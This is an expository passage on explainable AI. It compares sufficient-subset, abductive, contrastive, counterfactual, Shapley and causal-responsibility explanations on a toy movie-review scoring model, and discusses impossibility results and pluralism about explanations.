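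Suppose that x1 has eight fixed word positions and that any word may appear in any position we leave free. {nice} no longer suffices, since the free positions could spell "very good" and raise the score to 0.9. A guarantee has to meet these conditions:

- "Nice" has to stay, or the review might score 0.
- The first "was" has to stay. The next position either holds "good" or could hold it, so a "very" in place of "was" would complete the phrase.
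- "The" or "movie" has to stay, to stop the first two positions from spelling "very good".
- For the same reason, two of the words from "good" to "actually" have to stay. The possible pairs are "it" with the second "was", "it" with "actually", and "good" with the second "was".

One abductive explanation therefore consists of "movie", the first "was", "it", the second "was" and "nice". There are six such explanations, each with five words. Two contain "good", but only because a position that holds "good" cannot hold "very". For x2, the abductive explanation is {very, good}. Changing the other words cannot undo the 0.9 while both of these are fixed, but if either is left free, replacing it could.

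The two standards can differ even more. The review "It lasted two hours." scores 0, as does a blank page, so its minimal sufficient subset is empty. Its abductive explanation is the whole review, because any free position could hold "nice". A reader learns little from either result. Carter and colleagues return no set at all when the fully masked input already reaches the threshold, because they consider such a decision a kind of default.

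A guarantee also depends on what counts as a possible input. If people could add words to x1, nothing would guarantee its score of 0.7, since someone could append "very good". Most of the inputs that force "was" and "it" into the explanation are meaningless strings of words that nobody would submit. Someone who must exclude every exception needs the five-word set, but {nice} is more informative about how the model scores ordinary reviews.

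*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) shows how to find such guarantees without listing every input. The method translates the model into logical or arithmetical constraints and starts with all features fixed at their actual values. It then frees one feature at a time and uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can hold together, to check whether the prediction could now change. If it could, the method fixes the feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free. After one check per feature, the features that are still fixed form an abductive explanation.

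The order of the questions affects the result. If we work through x1 from left to right, we can free "The", "good" and the second "was", which leaves "movie", the first "was", "it", "actually" and "nice". Working from right to left leaves "The", "good", "nice" and both occurrences of "was", and both answers are correct. Finding an explanation with the fewest possible features is much harder, and the number of solver calls it takes can grow exponentially with the number of features.

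Whether the search is practical depends mainly on the type of model. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk by a leading advocate of the approach, gives this picture for finding one explanation, based on work up to 2024:

| Type of model | Exact search |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers | Fast, with a proof that the time grows only polynomially |
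| Random forests, boosted trees, decision lists | Hard in the worst case, efficient in practice |
| Neural networks | Hard in the worst case, with some success in practice |
| Bayesian networks | Hard in the worst case and in practice |

The entry for neural networks is an improvement on the talk's chart for 2022, which still lists them as hard in practice. For models where computing an explanation is impractical, Marques-Silva proposes requiring the guarantee to hold only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. Finding one such explanation takes polynomial time for any model, because the search needs only the sample and the model's predictions on it. But the resulting rule can fail on any input outside the sample.

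Even a set of features that guarantees a prediction exactly may include features the model did not use. Huang and Marques-Silva use a small logical function that we can recast as a lending rule that checks income if the applicant has a job and savings otherwise. Take an applicant who has a job, enough income and enough savings. {job, income} guarantees approval. {income, savings} does too, because the applicant would pass either check, even though the rule did not check this applicant's savings.

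The set {income, savings} correctly identifies what settles the outcome, but it would be wrong as an account of the steps that led to it.

### Several sufficient sets for one prediction

The lending rule also shows that one prediction can have more than one minimal set. Camburu and colleagues give another example, without any logical guarantees. Their model rates the taste of a beer by linking each sentiment word to the nearest word for taste, smell or appearance, then returning the strongest sentiment about taste. "Good" and "refreshing" each count for 0.6. The review "Tastes good, refreshing." therefore scores 0.6 and has two minimal sufficient subsets, {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}.

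Explainers such as L2X and INVASE return one set by design. The method of Carter and colleagues can return several, but only if they have no features in common. In this review, "good" and "refreshing" are tied, so the method chooses arbitrarily which one to include with "Tastes". If it chooses "good", the search masks "Tastes" and "good", finds that "refreshing" alone scores 0, and stops. The reader never learns that "refreshing" would have worked just as well as "good". Carter and colleagues require non-overlapping sets to keep the search manageable and the list short, but their claim that the decision can be attributed unequivocally to the sets they find is too strong for this case.

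In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for multiple sufficient sets in a real image classifier. They divided each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 49 patches. A group of patches counted as sufficient if the classifier kept at least 90 per cent of its confidence when the rest of the image was blanked or blurred. For about 80 per cent of the images, at most ten patches, roughly a fifth of the image, were enough.

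With their widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per image when regions may not overlap, and 4.51 when two regions may share one patch. These averages do not fit their breakdown, in which 79 per cent of images have exactly one region when overlap is not allowed and 59 per cent have exactly one when a shared patch is allowed. The breakdown supports the weaker claim that at least 18 per cent of images have several separate regions, and at least 31 per cent have several if a shared patch is allowed. The search does not try every combination, so it may have missed some sufficient regions.

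In *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), Shitole and colleagues then tested whether people benefit from seeing more than one region. Participants saw two versions of an image with different parts covered, and had to say which one the classifier would be more confident about. A diagram of several sufficient regions raised their accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent, while ordinary heatmaps brought no significant improvement. The diagram also showed how far the classifier's confidence fell when patches were missing from a region. People did worse when they saw the regions without this information, so the gain does not come only from the number of explanations.

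### How close a score has to be

All these results depend on which outputs count as the same prediction. So far, 0.9 and 0.7 have been different results for x2. If we only require a minimum score, the sets change:

| Lowest score that counts | Minimal sufficient subsets of x2 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | {good, very} |
| 0.7 | {nice} and {good, very} |
| 0.6 | {nice} and {good} |

At a threshold of 0.6, "very" is no longer in the explanation, and "nice", which was not in the explanation of the 0.9, is enough on its own. The model and the review are the same in every row. When a bank approves every applicant above a certain score, that score is the threshold. For a sentiment score, somebody has to choose one, and the published choices vary. Carter and colleagues use 0.85 for the aroma of beer and 0.7 for handwritten digits, while Shitole and colleagues use 90 per cent of the original confidence.

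The threshold also affects guarantees. To guarantee a score of exactly 0.7 for x1, we had to fix five words, four of them only to keep "very good" out of the review. If a score of at least 0.7 is enough, we no longer need to exclude "very good", because it would raise the score to 0.9. {nice} is then an abductive explanation by itself, and the rule "if a review contains 'nice', the score is at least 0.7" holds for every review, including x1 and x2.

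## The view that an explanation says what would change the prediction

A sufficient set shows what was enough for a prediction, but people who ask why something happened often want to know what would have made a difference. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Bob, whose bank turns down his mortgage application. The intuitive explanation is his bad credit, because with good credit he would have got the loan. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that most recent definitions of what caused a particular event build on it. On this view, an explanation lists the features that were necessary for the prediction.

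### Leaving out one word

In the notation of the value function, the leave-one-out score of feature i is

v(N) − v(N without i).

For x2, removing "good" or "very" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, so each word gets 0.2. Removing "nice" changes nothing, so it gets 0. The Shapley value gives "good" much more credit than "very", because the model also gives "good" a score of 0.6 when it appears alone. In the full review, however, the model's first rule needs both words, and removing either has the same effect.

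Leave-one-out scores can also distinguish models that Shapley values cannot. The earlier model that returns 0.7 only when both "nice" and "good" are present, and 0.1 for "nice" alone, has the same Shapley values for x1 as m. However, removing "good" lowers that model's output by 0.6 but doesn't change m's output.

### Why this score and not another

A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model returns a different output. For x2, one is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was good", which scores 0.7. A *contrastive explanation* names only the features that have to change, here "very". More exactly, a set Y is a contrastive explanation if

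m(z) ≠ m(x) for some possible input z that agrees with x outside Y,

and no smaller set inside Y has this property. The contrastive explanations of x2 are {good} and {very}.

This definition accepts any other score as the contrast, but someone who asks "why 0.9?" may have a particular alternative in mind. These are the smallest removals that take x2 to each lower score:

| Question | Words to remove |
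|---|---|
| Why 0.9 and not 0.7? | "good" or "very" |
| Why 0.9 and not 0.6? | "nice" and "very" |
| Why 0.9 and not 0? | "nice" and "good" |

The answer to "why not 0?" includes "nice", which has a leave-one-out score of 0, and leaves out "very", which has a score of 0.2. So even people who agree that an explanation should show what would change the prediction can disagree about whether to include "nice", if they compare 0.9 with different alternative scores.

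For models with many features, a program has to search for counterfactuals. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a well-known method that looks for the input c with the smallest value of

loss(m(c), y) + λ × distance(c, x),

where y is the output the user wants. The loss measures how far c is from producing that output, and λ sets how much closeness to the original input counts. Somebody has to choose the distance, for example by deciding how many euros of income are as large a change as one year of age. A later program, DiCE, returns several counterfactuals and favours ones that differ from each other.

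### How necessary and sufficient sets fit together

Marques-Silva illustrates the relation between contrastive and abductive explanations with a small decision tree that has four features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the tree returns the value of feature 3. If feature 1 is 0, the tree returns 1 when feature 2 is 1, and the value of feature 4 when feature 2 is 0. The input (0, 0, 1, 1) therefore gives 1.

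Two minimal sets of features guarantee this result, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. With feature 4 fixed at 1, the output can become 0 only if features 1 and 3 both change, so fixing either of them as well guarantees the result. The contrastive explanations are {4} and {1, 3}. Changing feature 4 alone gives 0, and so does changing features 1 and 3 together, but changing only feature 1 or only feature 3 does not.

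Each abductive explanation here shares a feature with each contrastive one, and this is always true. If the two had no feature in common, we could change the prediction by changing only the contrastive features, which is impossible because the abductive features, still fixed, guarantee the prediction. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, the features outside it cannot include a whole contrastive explanation. Changing them therefore cannot alter the prediction, so the set guarantees it. The abductive explanations are thus exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the same is true with the two kinds swapped. Marques-Silva traces the result to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

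The duality also explains why all six abductive explanations of x1 include the first "was". Replacing that word with "very" changes the score, so {was} is a contrastive explanation. When a contrastive explanation has only one feature, every abductive explanation must include that feature.

A complete list of one kind of set therefore determines the complete list of the other, but a single set is not enough. Someone given only {1, 4} cannot tell that changing feature 4 alone would reverse the result while changing feature 1 alone would not.

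### When two features each suffice

The but-for test fails when a result has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose we only ask why x1 scored at least 0.6. Either "nice" or "good" would have been enough, so removing only one doesn't change the result. By the test, neither word was necessary, even though removing both lowers the score to 0. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Their standard example is a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, where either alone would have started the fire.

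Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation* in 2001 that allows for such cases. Roughly, lightning is a cause if the fire would have depended on it under some change to the other circumstances. If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same argument. Further conditions exclude changes that would make almost anything a cause.

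Halpern tightened the definition in 2015 so that we may hold other circumstances as they actually were, but not change them. Since the arsonist did drop the match, the only cause is the pair of events, and lightning is just part of it. If the fire had needed both events, each would be a cause by itself. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that this arguably gets the two cases backwards, and proposes an account in which the pair is the cause when the fire needs both events, and a single event is a cause when either is enough. The disagreement resembles the one about features. Preventing the overdetermined fire requires removing both events, but either one is enough to produce it. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful.

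Actual causation sorts events into causes and non-causes, while Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees. A cause has responsibility

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the result depends on it. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because one changed vote would reverse the outcome. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people must change sides before one vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. For x2, the degrees depend on which result we explain:

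| Result | Smallest removals that undo it | "nice" | "good" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.9 | {good}, {very} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| at least 0.7 | {nice, good}, {nice, very} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| at least 0.6 | {nice, good} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In every row, a word's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest removal that includes it. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) proves a matching result for faulty components in a machine and also applies responsibility to a classifier with four features. Changing one feature reverses the classifier's decision, so that feature gets 1. Changing another does so only if two more features also change, so it gets 1/3. The calculation needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, but it is intractable in the worst case for large models.

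Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes an experiment in which participants counted triangles in a game and then rated each player's responsibility for the result. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the ratings better than a plain but-for test did. But the formula can seem to divide responsibility too evenly. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies Halpern's modified definition to the forest fire example and gets 1/2 for each event, only because the cause has two parts. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* finds such equal shares unsatisfying because they ignore the context.

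Responsibility also depends on how much of the process we describe. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we record only who threw, the two are interchangeable. If we also record whose rock hit, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. In x1, "nice" is in Suzy's position, because the model checks for it before "good". If we record only the words and the result "at least 0.6", we should give each word 1/2, but if we also record which rule applied, we can give "good" 0.

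### Whether highly ranked features are necessary or sufficient

Mothilal and colleagues use actual causation to define two measures for a feature in a trained model. *Necessity* is how often changing the feature changes the prediction. *Sufficiency* is how often the prediction stays the same when the feature is fixed and the others vary. They argue that counterfactual programs search for necessary features, while explainers such as LIME and SHAP tend to favor sufficient ones.

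A model with two features between 0 and 1 shows the difference. It returns 1 if 0.45a + 0.1b is at least 0.5, and the input is a = 1, b = 1. The total is 0.55, so reducing a by a little over 0.11 reverses the result, as does reducing b by a little over 0.5. A poster by Mothilal and colleagues gives the scores:

| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Share of counterfactuals that change the feature, basic search | 0.98 | 0.97 |
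| Share of counterfactuals that change the feature, DiCE | 1.00 | 0.98 |

LIME and SHAP give feature *a* several times the weight of feature *b* because *a* has a larger coefficient. The counterfactual programs change both features almost every time, so the two features get nearly equal scores.

Mothilal and colleagues then took 200 test inputs from each of three datasets about income and credit. To measure necessity, they let the programs change only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. In German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of these features reached a necessity of 50 per cent, and many were below 30. The features outside the top three could change the prediction in almost every case. To measure sufficiency, they fixed a top feature and let all the others vary. In German-Credit and the income data, the programs still found counterfactuals nearly 100 per cent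 of the time, so the measured sufficiency was close to zero.

The rankings were not worthless, since higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. In the third dataset, changing the top feature, a loan grade, was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual. The German-Credit comparison also sets one feature against 17 others, which gives the others a large advantage. The sufficiency test is strict too, because the programs search for a change that alters the prediction. Even when they find one, most changes might still leave the prediction unchanged.

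Even so, the methods often disagreed about which features mattered. LIME ranked the two features that DiCE changed most often in German-Credit only 13th and 18th. On hospital data with more than 200 features, the top-ranked features were triage information for DiCE, the patient's main complaint for LIME, and demographic features for SHAP.

### What weights reveal about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether anyone can work out the effect of changing a feature from its weight. They consider methods with two properties:

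- A method is *complete* if the weights add up to m(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline. This is efficiency under another name.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's weight is what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Together, these properties determine the weights in any model that is a sum of single-feature functions. Each feature's weight is the value of its function at the input minus the average of that function over the baseline. The function's behavior near the input does not affect this difference.

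Take two models with one feature z, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

- f(z) = z.
- g(z) = 3z up to z = 0.5, and 2 − z from there on.

Both f and g return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives z a weight of 1 in both. But if we raise z to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.9. A weight of 0 can mislead too. The function that returns the larger of z and 1 − z equals 1 at both the baseline and the input, so z gets a weight of 0, even though the function equals f near the input. By linearity, adding separate functions of other features leaves the weight of z unchanged, so the same problem occurs in models with more features.

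The general result needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the baseline must include some of those values. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any local behaviour and any weight, the class contains a model with both. They keep the function fixed near the input and change it elsewhere until the average over the baseline produces the desired weight.

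Now suppose someone uses only the weight to decide whether a model is rising or falling near the input. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of recognising a rising model, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of recognising a falling one. The main theorem states that, for every such rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule that answers "rising" 90 per cent of the time for f must do the same for g, where that answer is wrong. So no rule can do better on both functions than tossing a coin, which is right half the time for each.

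The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, and a typical model might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a simple family, azⁿ − z at the input 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the weight and the slope differ in sign in at least a quarter of cases. This is correct for baselines that average zero, a condition the proposition in the main text omits. With n = 2 and the baseline fixed at 0.9, the signs differ only about 1 per cent of the time.

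Their experiments used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three image collections. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and drew 20 test inputs. Accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 80 to 100 per cent. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then tried to determine from the weights whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

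SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including the slope and LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to random guessing, so completeness and linearity can't fully explain the failures there.

The poor result on the first question may be partly due to the test's assumption that a higher weight is evidence that increasing the feature would raise the output. With f(z) = z and a baseline of 0, the input −1 gets a weight of −1, although raising z raises the output. Many inputs lie below a baseline of average values, so the test can fail even on a linear model. No input lies below a baseline of minimum values, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline. Dividing each weight by the difference between the feature's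 value and the baseline would fix this problem, but the theorem would still apply because it covers every way of interpreting the weights.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the altered inputs instead. To find out whether it depends on a feature, we sample n values near the input and check whether any of them moves the output. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, and we want to detect a change of ε within a distance δ. They show that the test never raises a false alarm and has sensitivity

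1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, the estimate is about 20,000 runs.

Completeness and linearity can coexist, and the theorem is about methods that have both. It shows that the effect of a local change cannot be reliably inferred from those methods' weights. Lacking these properties does not make a method reliable either. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proves that its scores are neither complete nor linear, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing that the method computes. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, but that does not show whether its scores predict the effects of changes.

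### Whether Shapley values were meant for this question

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are defined to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, not to show what happens if one feature changes slightly. They divide that difference correctly for both f and g. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attribution failures occur when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Two years before the theorem, Kumar and colleagues observed that Shapley-based methods are not explicitly designed to show people how to change a result.

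The reply justifies the definition but not a common use of it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' relative risk of death. The values alone cannot support that conclusion, because it is about what would happen without the criteria.

Changing the baseline can bring Shapley values closer to answering what would change the prediction. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) compares the input with a set of its counterfactuals instead of with average data. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting values match how often each feature changes across the counterfactuals.

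For x2, we can take the version without "very" as the baseline. Only one word differs, so "very" gets the full 0.2, which is its leave-one-out score. We could instead use the version without "nice" and "good", which scores 0. "Nice" then adds 0.7 if we restore it before "good" and nothing if we restore it after, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 0.35, even though removing only "nice" from the full review leaves the score at 0.9.

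## The view that there is no single correct explanation

The Shapley value, the minimal sufficient subset and the leave-one-out score each give a definite but different explanation of x2. Camburu and colleagues compare the first two and argue that neither should be preferred, because they describe different things. Shapley explainers describe how the model behaves in a *neighbourhood* of the input, which includes shortened versions of it. Sufficient-subset explainers are *pointwise*, meaning that they describe only the prediction for the full review. "Nice" therefore belongs in the neighbourhood explanation of x2 but not in the pointwise one.

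The distinction is useful but not exact. A search for minimal sufficient subsets also runs the model on shortened reviews, so the two kinds of explainer differ mainly in how they use the results. Camburu and colleagues also write that the pointwise explanation rewards only features that are "crucial inside the full coalition". That fits x2, but not their beer review, "Tastes good, refreshing.", where {Tastes, good} is a minimal sufficient subset even though the score stays at 0.6 without "good". The phrase better describes necessary features, which are then a third candidate for the ground truth. Camburu and colleagues allow for this, since they claim only that there are at least two.

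They would leave the choice of explanation to users, who need not settle on one kind permanently, and would have developers state which kind their explainer aims to give. Someone who has both explanations of x1 learns that "nice" is enough for the score, and that "good" is redundant beside it but still informative about the model in general. It is less clear how often the choice arises. They write in the paper that there is more than one ground truth "in certain cases", while Camburu's thesis uses the word "often". The examples are hand-written, so they support only the weaker claim that this happens in certain cases.

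### Why researchers expected one answer

Camburu and colleagues found only one earlier hint of the problem, the remark by Sundararajan and colleagues that preferring one answer for min(1, 3) is subjective. Camburu's group read Lundberg and Lee's user study as implying that the Shapley division is the only correct one. The papers on L2X and INVASE compared sufficient-subset explainers with Shapley explainers on artificial datasets, to see which could find the features known to matter. The comparison was fair because both kinds of explanation pick out the same features in those datasets. Neither paper mentions this condition, so a reader could easily conclude that the comparison would be fair on any data.

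The difference was probably also hard to see in simple inputs, since the two targets identify the same words in every review that contains exactly one of the phrases "very good", "nice" and "good". For "The movie was very good.", the Shapley values are 0.75 for "good" and 0.15 for "very", and the minimal sufficient subset consists of the same two words. The explanations differ only when a review contains a second phrase that could support the prediction without the first.

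*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on reverse-engineering neural networks, also suggests a psychological reason. People like explanations that combine their observations into one coherent account, and several incompatible explanations leave them feeling that the matter is unresolved. This may be why the assumption of a single correct explanation is attractive, but it doesn't show what the designers of L2X or SHAP were thinking.

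### Explainers as simple approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a mathematical version of the view. It starts from the idea behind the explainer LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which is that even a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one near a particular input. LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear function to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that function are the explanation.

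In general, let f be the model, x₀ the input and G a class of simple functions. Let Z be a distribution of random alterations ξ, which defines the neighbourhood, and let ℓ be a loss that measures how far a simple function g is from f. The explanation is the function in G with the smallest expected loss:

g* = argmin E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with g in G and ξ drawn from Z.

The loss has to be zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues show that eight popular explainers fit this pattern with a linear g:

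| Explainer | Neighbourhood | What the fit compares |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with the factor close to 1 | Slopes |
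| LIME | Some features set to zero, with more weight near the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Some features set to zero, with Shapley's weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Drops in output |

The proof for the slope methods starts from the fact that a linear function has the same slope everywhere. The constant that minimises the squared differences from a set of slopes is their average. SmoothGrad returns the average slope over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line from zero to the input and multiplies the result by the input.

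The table explains why the two methods disagreed earlier about min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Each finds the linear function that best fits the model, but over a different set of points. Integrated Gradients uses the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), where the model equals x₁, so the credits (1, 0) fit perfectly. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works by fitting, uses the four points where each number is either 0 or its actual value. The model returns 1 at (1, 3) and 0 at the other three. A linear function that has to match the model at (0, 0) and (1, 3) fits best with credits of 0.5 each, which miss by 0.5 at the two remaining points.

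We can also hold everything fixed except the neighbourhood. Suppose we fit a linear function with a constant term to the outputs for the shortened versions of x2, and change only how much each version counts:

| Versions of x2 that count | "nice" | "good" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equally | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| All eight, with Shapley's weights | 0.367 | 0.417 | 0.117 |
| Almost only the full review and those missing one word | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

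As we narrow LIME's neighbourhood, its scores approach those in the last row, which equal the leave-one-out scores. A user can move "nice" from second place to no credit by changing only the neighbourhood's width.

The framework leaves out attribution methods such as DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM. It also covers only feature weights, so it does not apply to sufficient subsets or counterfactuals. It therefore explains why attribution methods disagree with each other, which is only part of what Camburu and colleagues describe.

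### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues call their main result a *no-free-lunch theorem*, after similar results in learning theory. Write ℓ(f, g, x) for the error of g at the input x, and let

d(f, G) = min over g in G of ( max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ).

The quantity d(f, G) is the largest error of the best simple function, and it measures how far the model is from being simple. By the theorem, however well an explanation g* fits in one neighbourhood of x₀, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of x₀ is at least d(f, G).

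To prove this, we can use the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* is most wrong as the new neighbourhood. Since the line includes that input, the largest error on it is the largest error g* makes anywhere. That error is at least d(f, G), because no function in G has a largest error smaller than d(f, G).

In the earlier example, the model is min(x₁, x₂), with both numbers between 0 and 3. The explanation that Integrated Gradients gives for (1, 3) corresponds to the function x₁, which returns 3 at (3, 0), where the model returns 0. Among functions of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/3 has the smallest worst-case error, which is 1, so every explanation of this form is off by at least 1 somewhere.

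The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The new neighbourhood may extend to an input far from x₀ that no user will ever encounter, and the proof guarantees a large error only at the far end of that neighbourhood. The theorem also does not show that another explanation would do better there. Showing that requires examples, such as the line from (1, 3) to (3, 0), on which (x₁ + x₂)/3 is never off by more than 1. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood, and the examples support this at least as much as the theorem does.

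They also tested the idea on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, since altering unimportant features should hardly change it. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. The choice of test therefore strongly affects which explainer does best.

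*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a related result about changes in the data. If a simplified explanation is wrong on a rare kind of input, a modest shift towards that kind makes the error visible, even though the model has not changed. The paper recommends using a collection of explanations, partly because a finite dataset cannot show which one reflects the truth. That reason does not apply to the review model, which we already know completely.

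### When the model is itself simple

If the model f belongs to G, then d(f, G) is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any error. One explanation can then be the best in many neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues use this case as a test called *model recovery*. An explainer passes if, when the model is in G, some setting of the explainer's noise makes it return that model.

The model 2x₁ + 3x₂ outputs 11 at the input (4, 1). Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they can recover the coefficients, (2, 3). The other five methods multiply each coefficient by its input value and return (8, 3), so they fail. Han and colleagues found the same split with a linear model of life expectancy. Three of those five, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, do pass when features are either present or absent, as words are.

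Whether (8, 3) is a mistake depends on what someone wants to know. The two weights add up to 11 and are the correct contributions of the features compared with an input of zeros. The coefficients are the rates at which the output rises with each feature. The first feature contributes more, although the second has the steeper slope. Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss repairs the failure. For Integrated Gradients, the change amounts to no longer multiplying by the input. But this also replaces contributions with slopes, so the test favours people who want to know the slopes. Even a linear model, for which the choice of neighbourhood need not matter, therefore has two correct lists of weights.

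An explainer that compares sin(πx) only at x = 0 and x = 1 fails in a way that is harder to excuse. The function is 0 at both points, so the explainer gives x a weight of zero, and it will not reveal that the output rises and falls in between, however many times it is run.

### Explanations as answers to why-questions

Philosophers of science had a similar debate decades earlier. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the wording of such a question leaves parts of it unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses his example, "Why is this conductor warped?" One unstated part is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives. The speaker may be asking why this conductor is warped when another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight.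 Another is the *relevance relation*, the kind of reason the speaker wants, which could be what caused the warping or what purpose the shape serves in a power station.

The question "Why did x2 score 0.9?" specifies neither a contrast nor a relevance relation. A baseline or an alternative score supplies the contrast, and a sense of "mattered" supplies the relevance relation. Even with the contrast fixed as the score of 0 for a blank review, different relevance relations give different answers, which can all be true. Someone who asks for average contributions gets weights for all three words, someone who asks which words were enough gets "good" and "very", and someone who asks for the smallest removal that lowers the score to 0 gets "nice" and "good".

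Several works on explainable AI build on this approach. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes a framework in which users specify the kind of explanation they want as a relevance relation. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) classifies explanations by what people are asking for, to clarify what "explanation" means in each context. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reports the pragmatist conclusion that no explanation is ideal in every context.

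*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) goes further and gives up the idea of a single correct explanation, since no single answer from an automated system is sure to explain its decision to everyone. The paper contrasts this with the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's position that an event can have several explanations if we can say how they are related. The review model meets Kim's condition because we can derive all the competing explanations from the same eight outputs. The example therefore supports Kim's moderate pluralism but doesn't require the paper's stronger version.

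Another argument for pluralism is based on the audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes correct explanations from good ones. A picture of an ape turning into a human may help a small child grasp evolution, although humans and apes descend from an ancestor that was not an ape. Camburu and colleagues' argument does not depend on simplifying for a beginner, because both of their explanations of x2 are true and an expert could want either.

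### Whether every explanation then becomes correct

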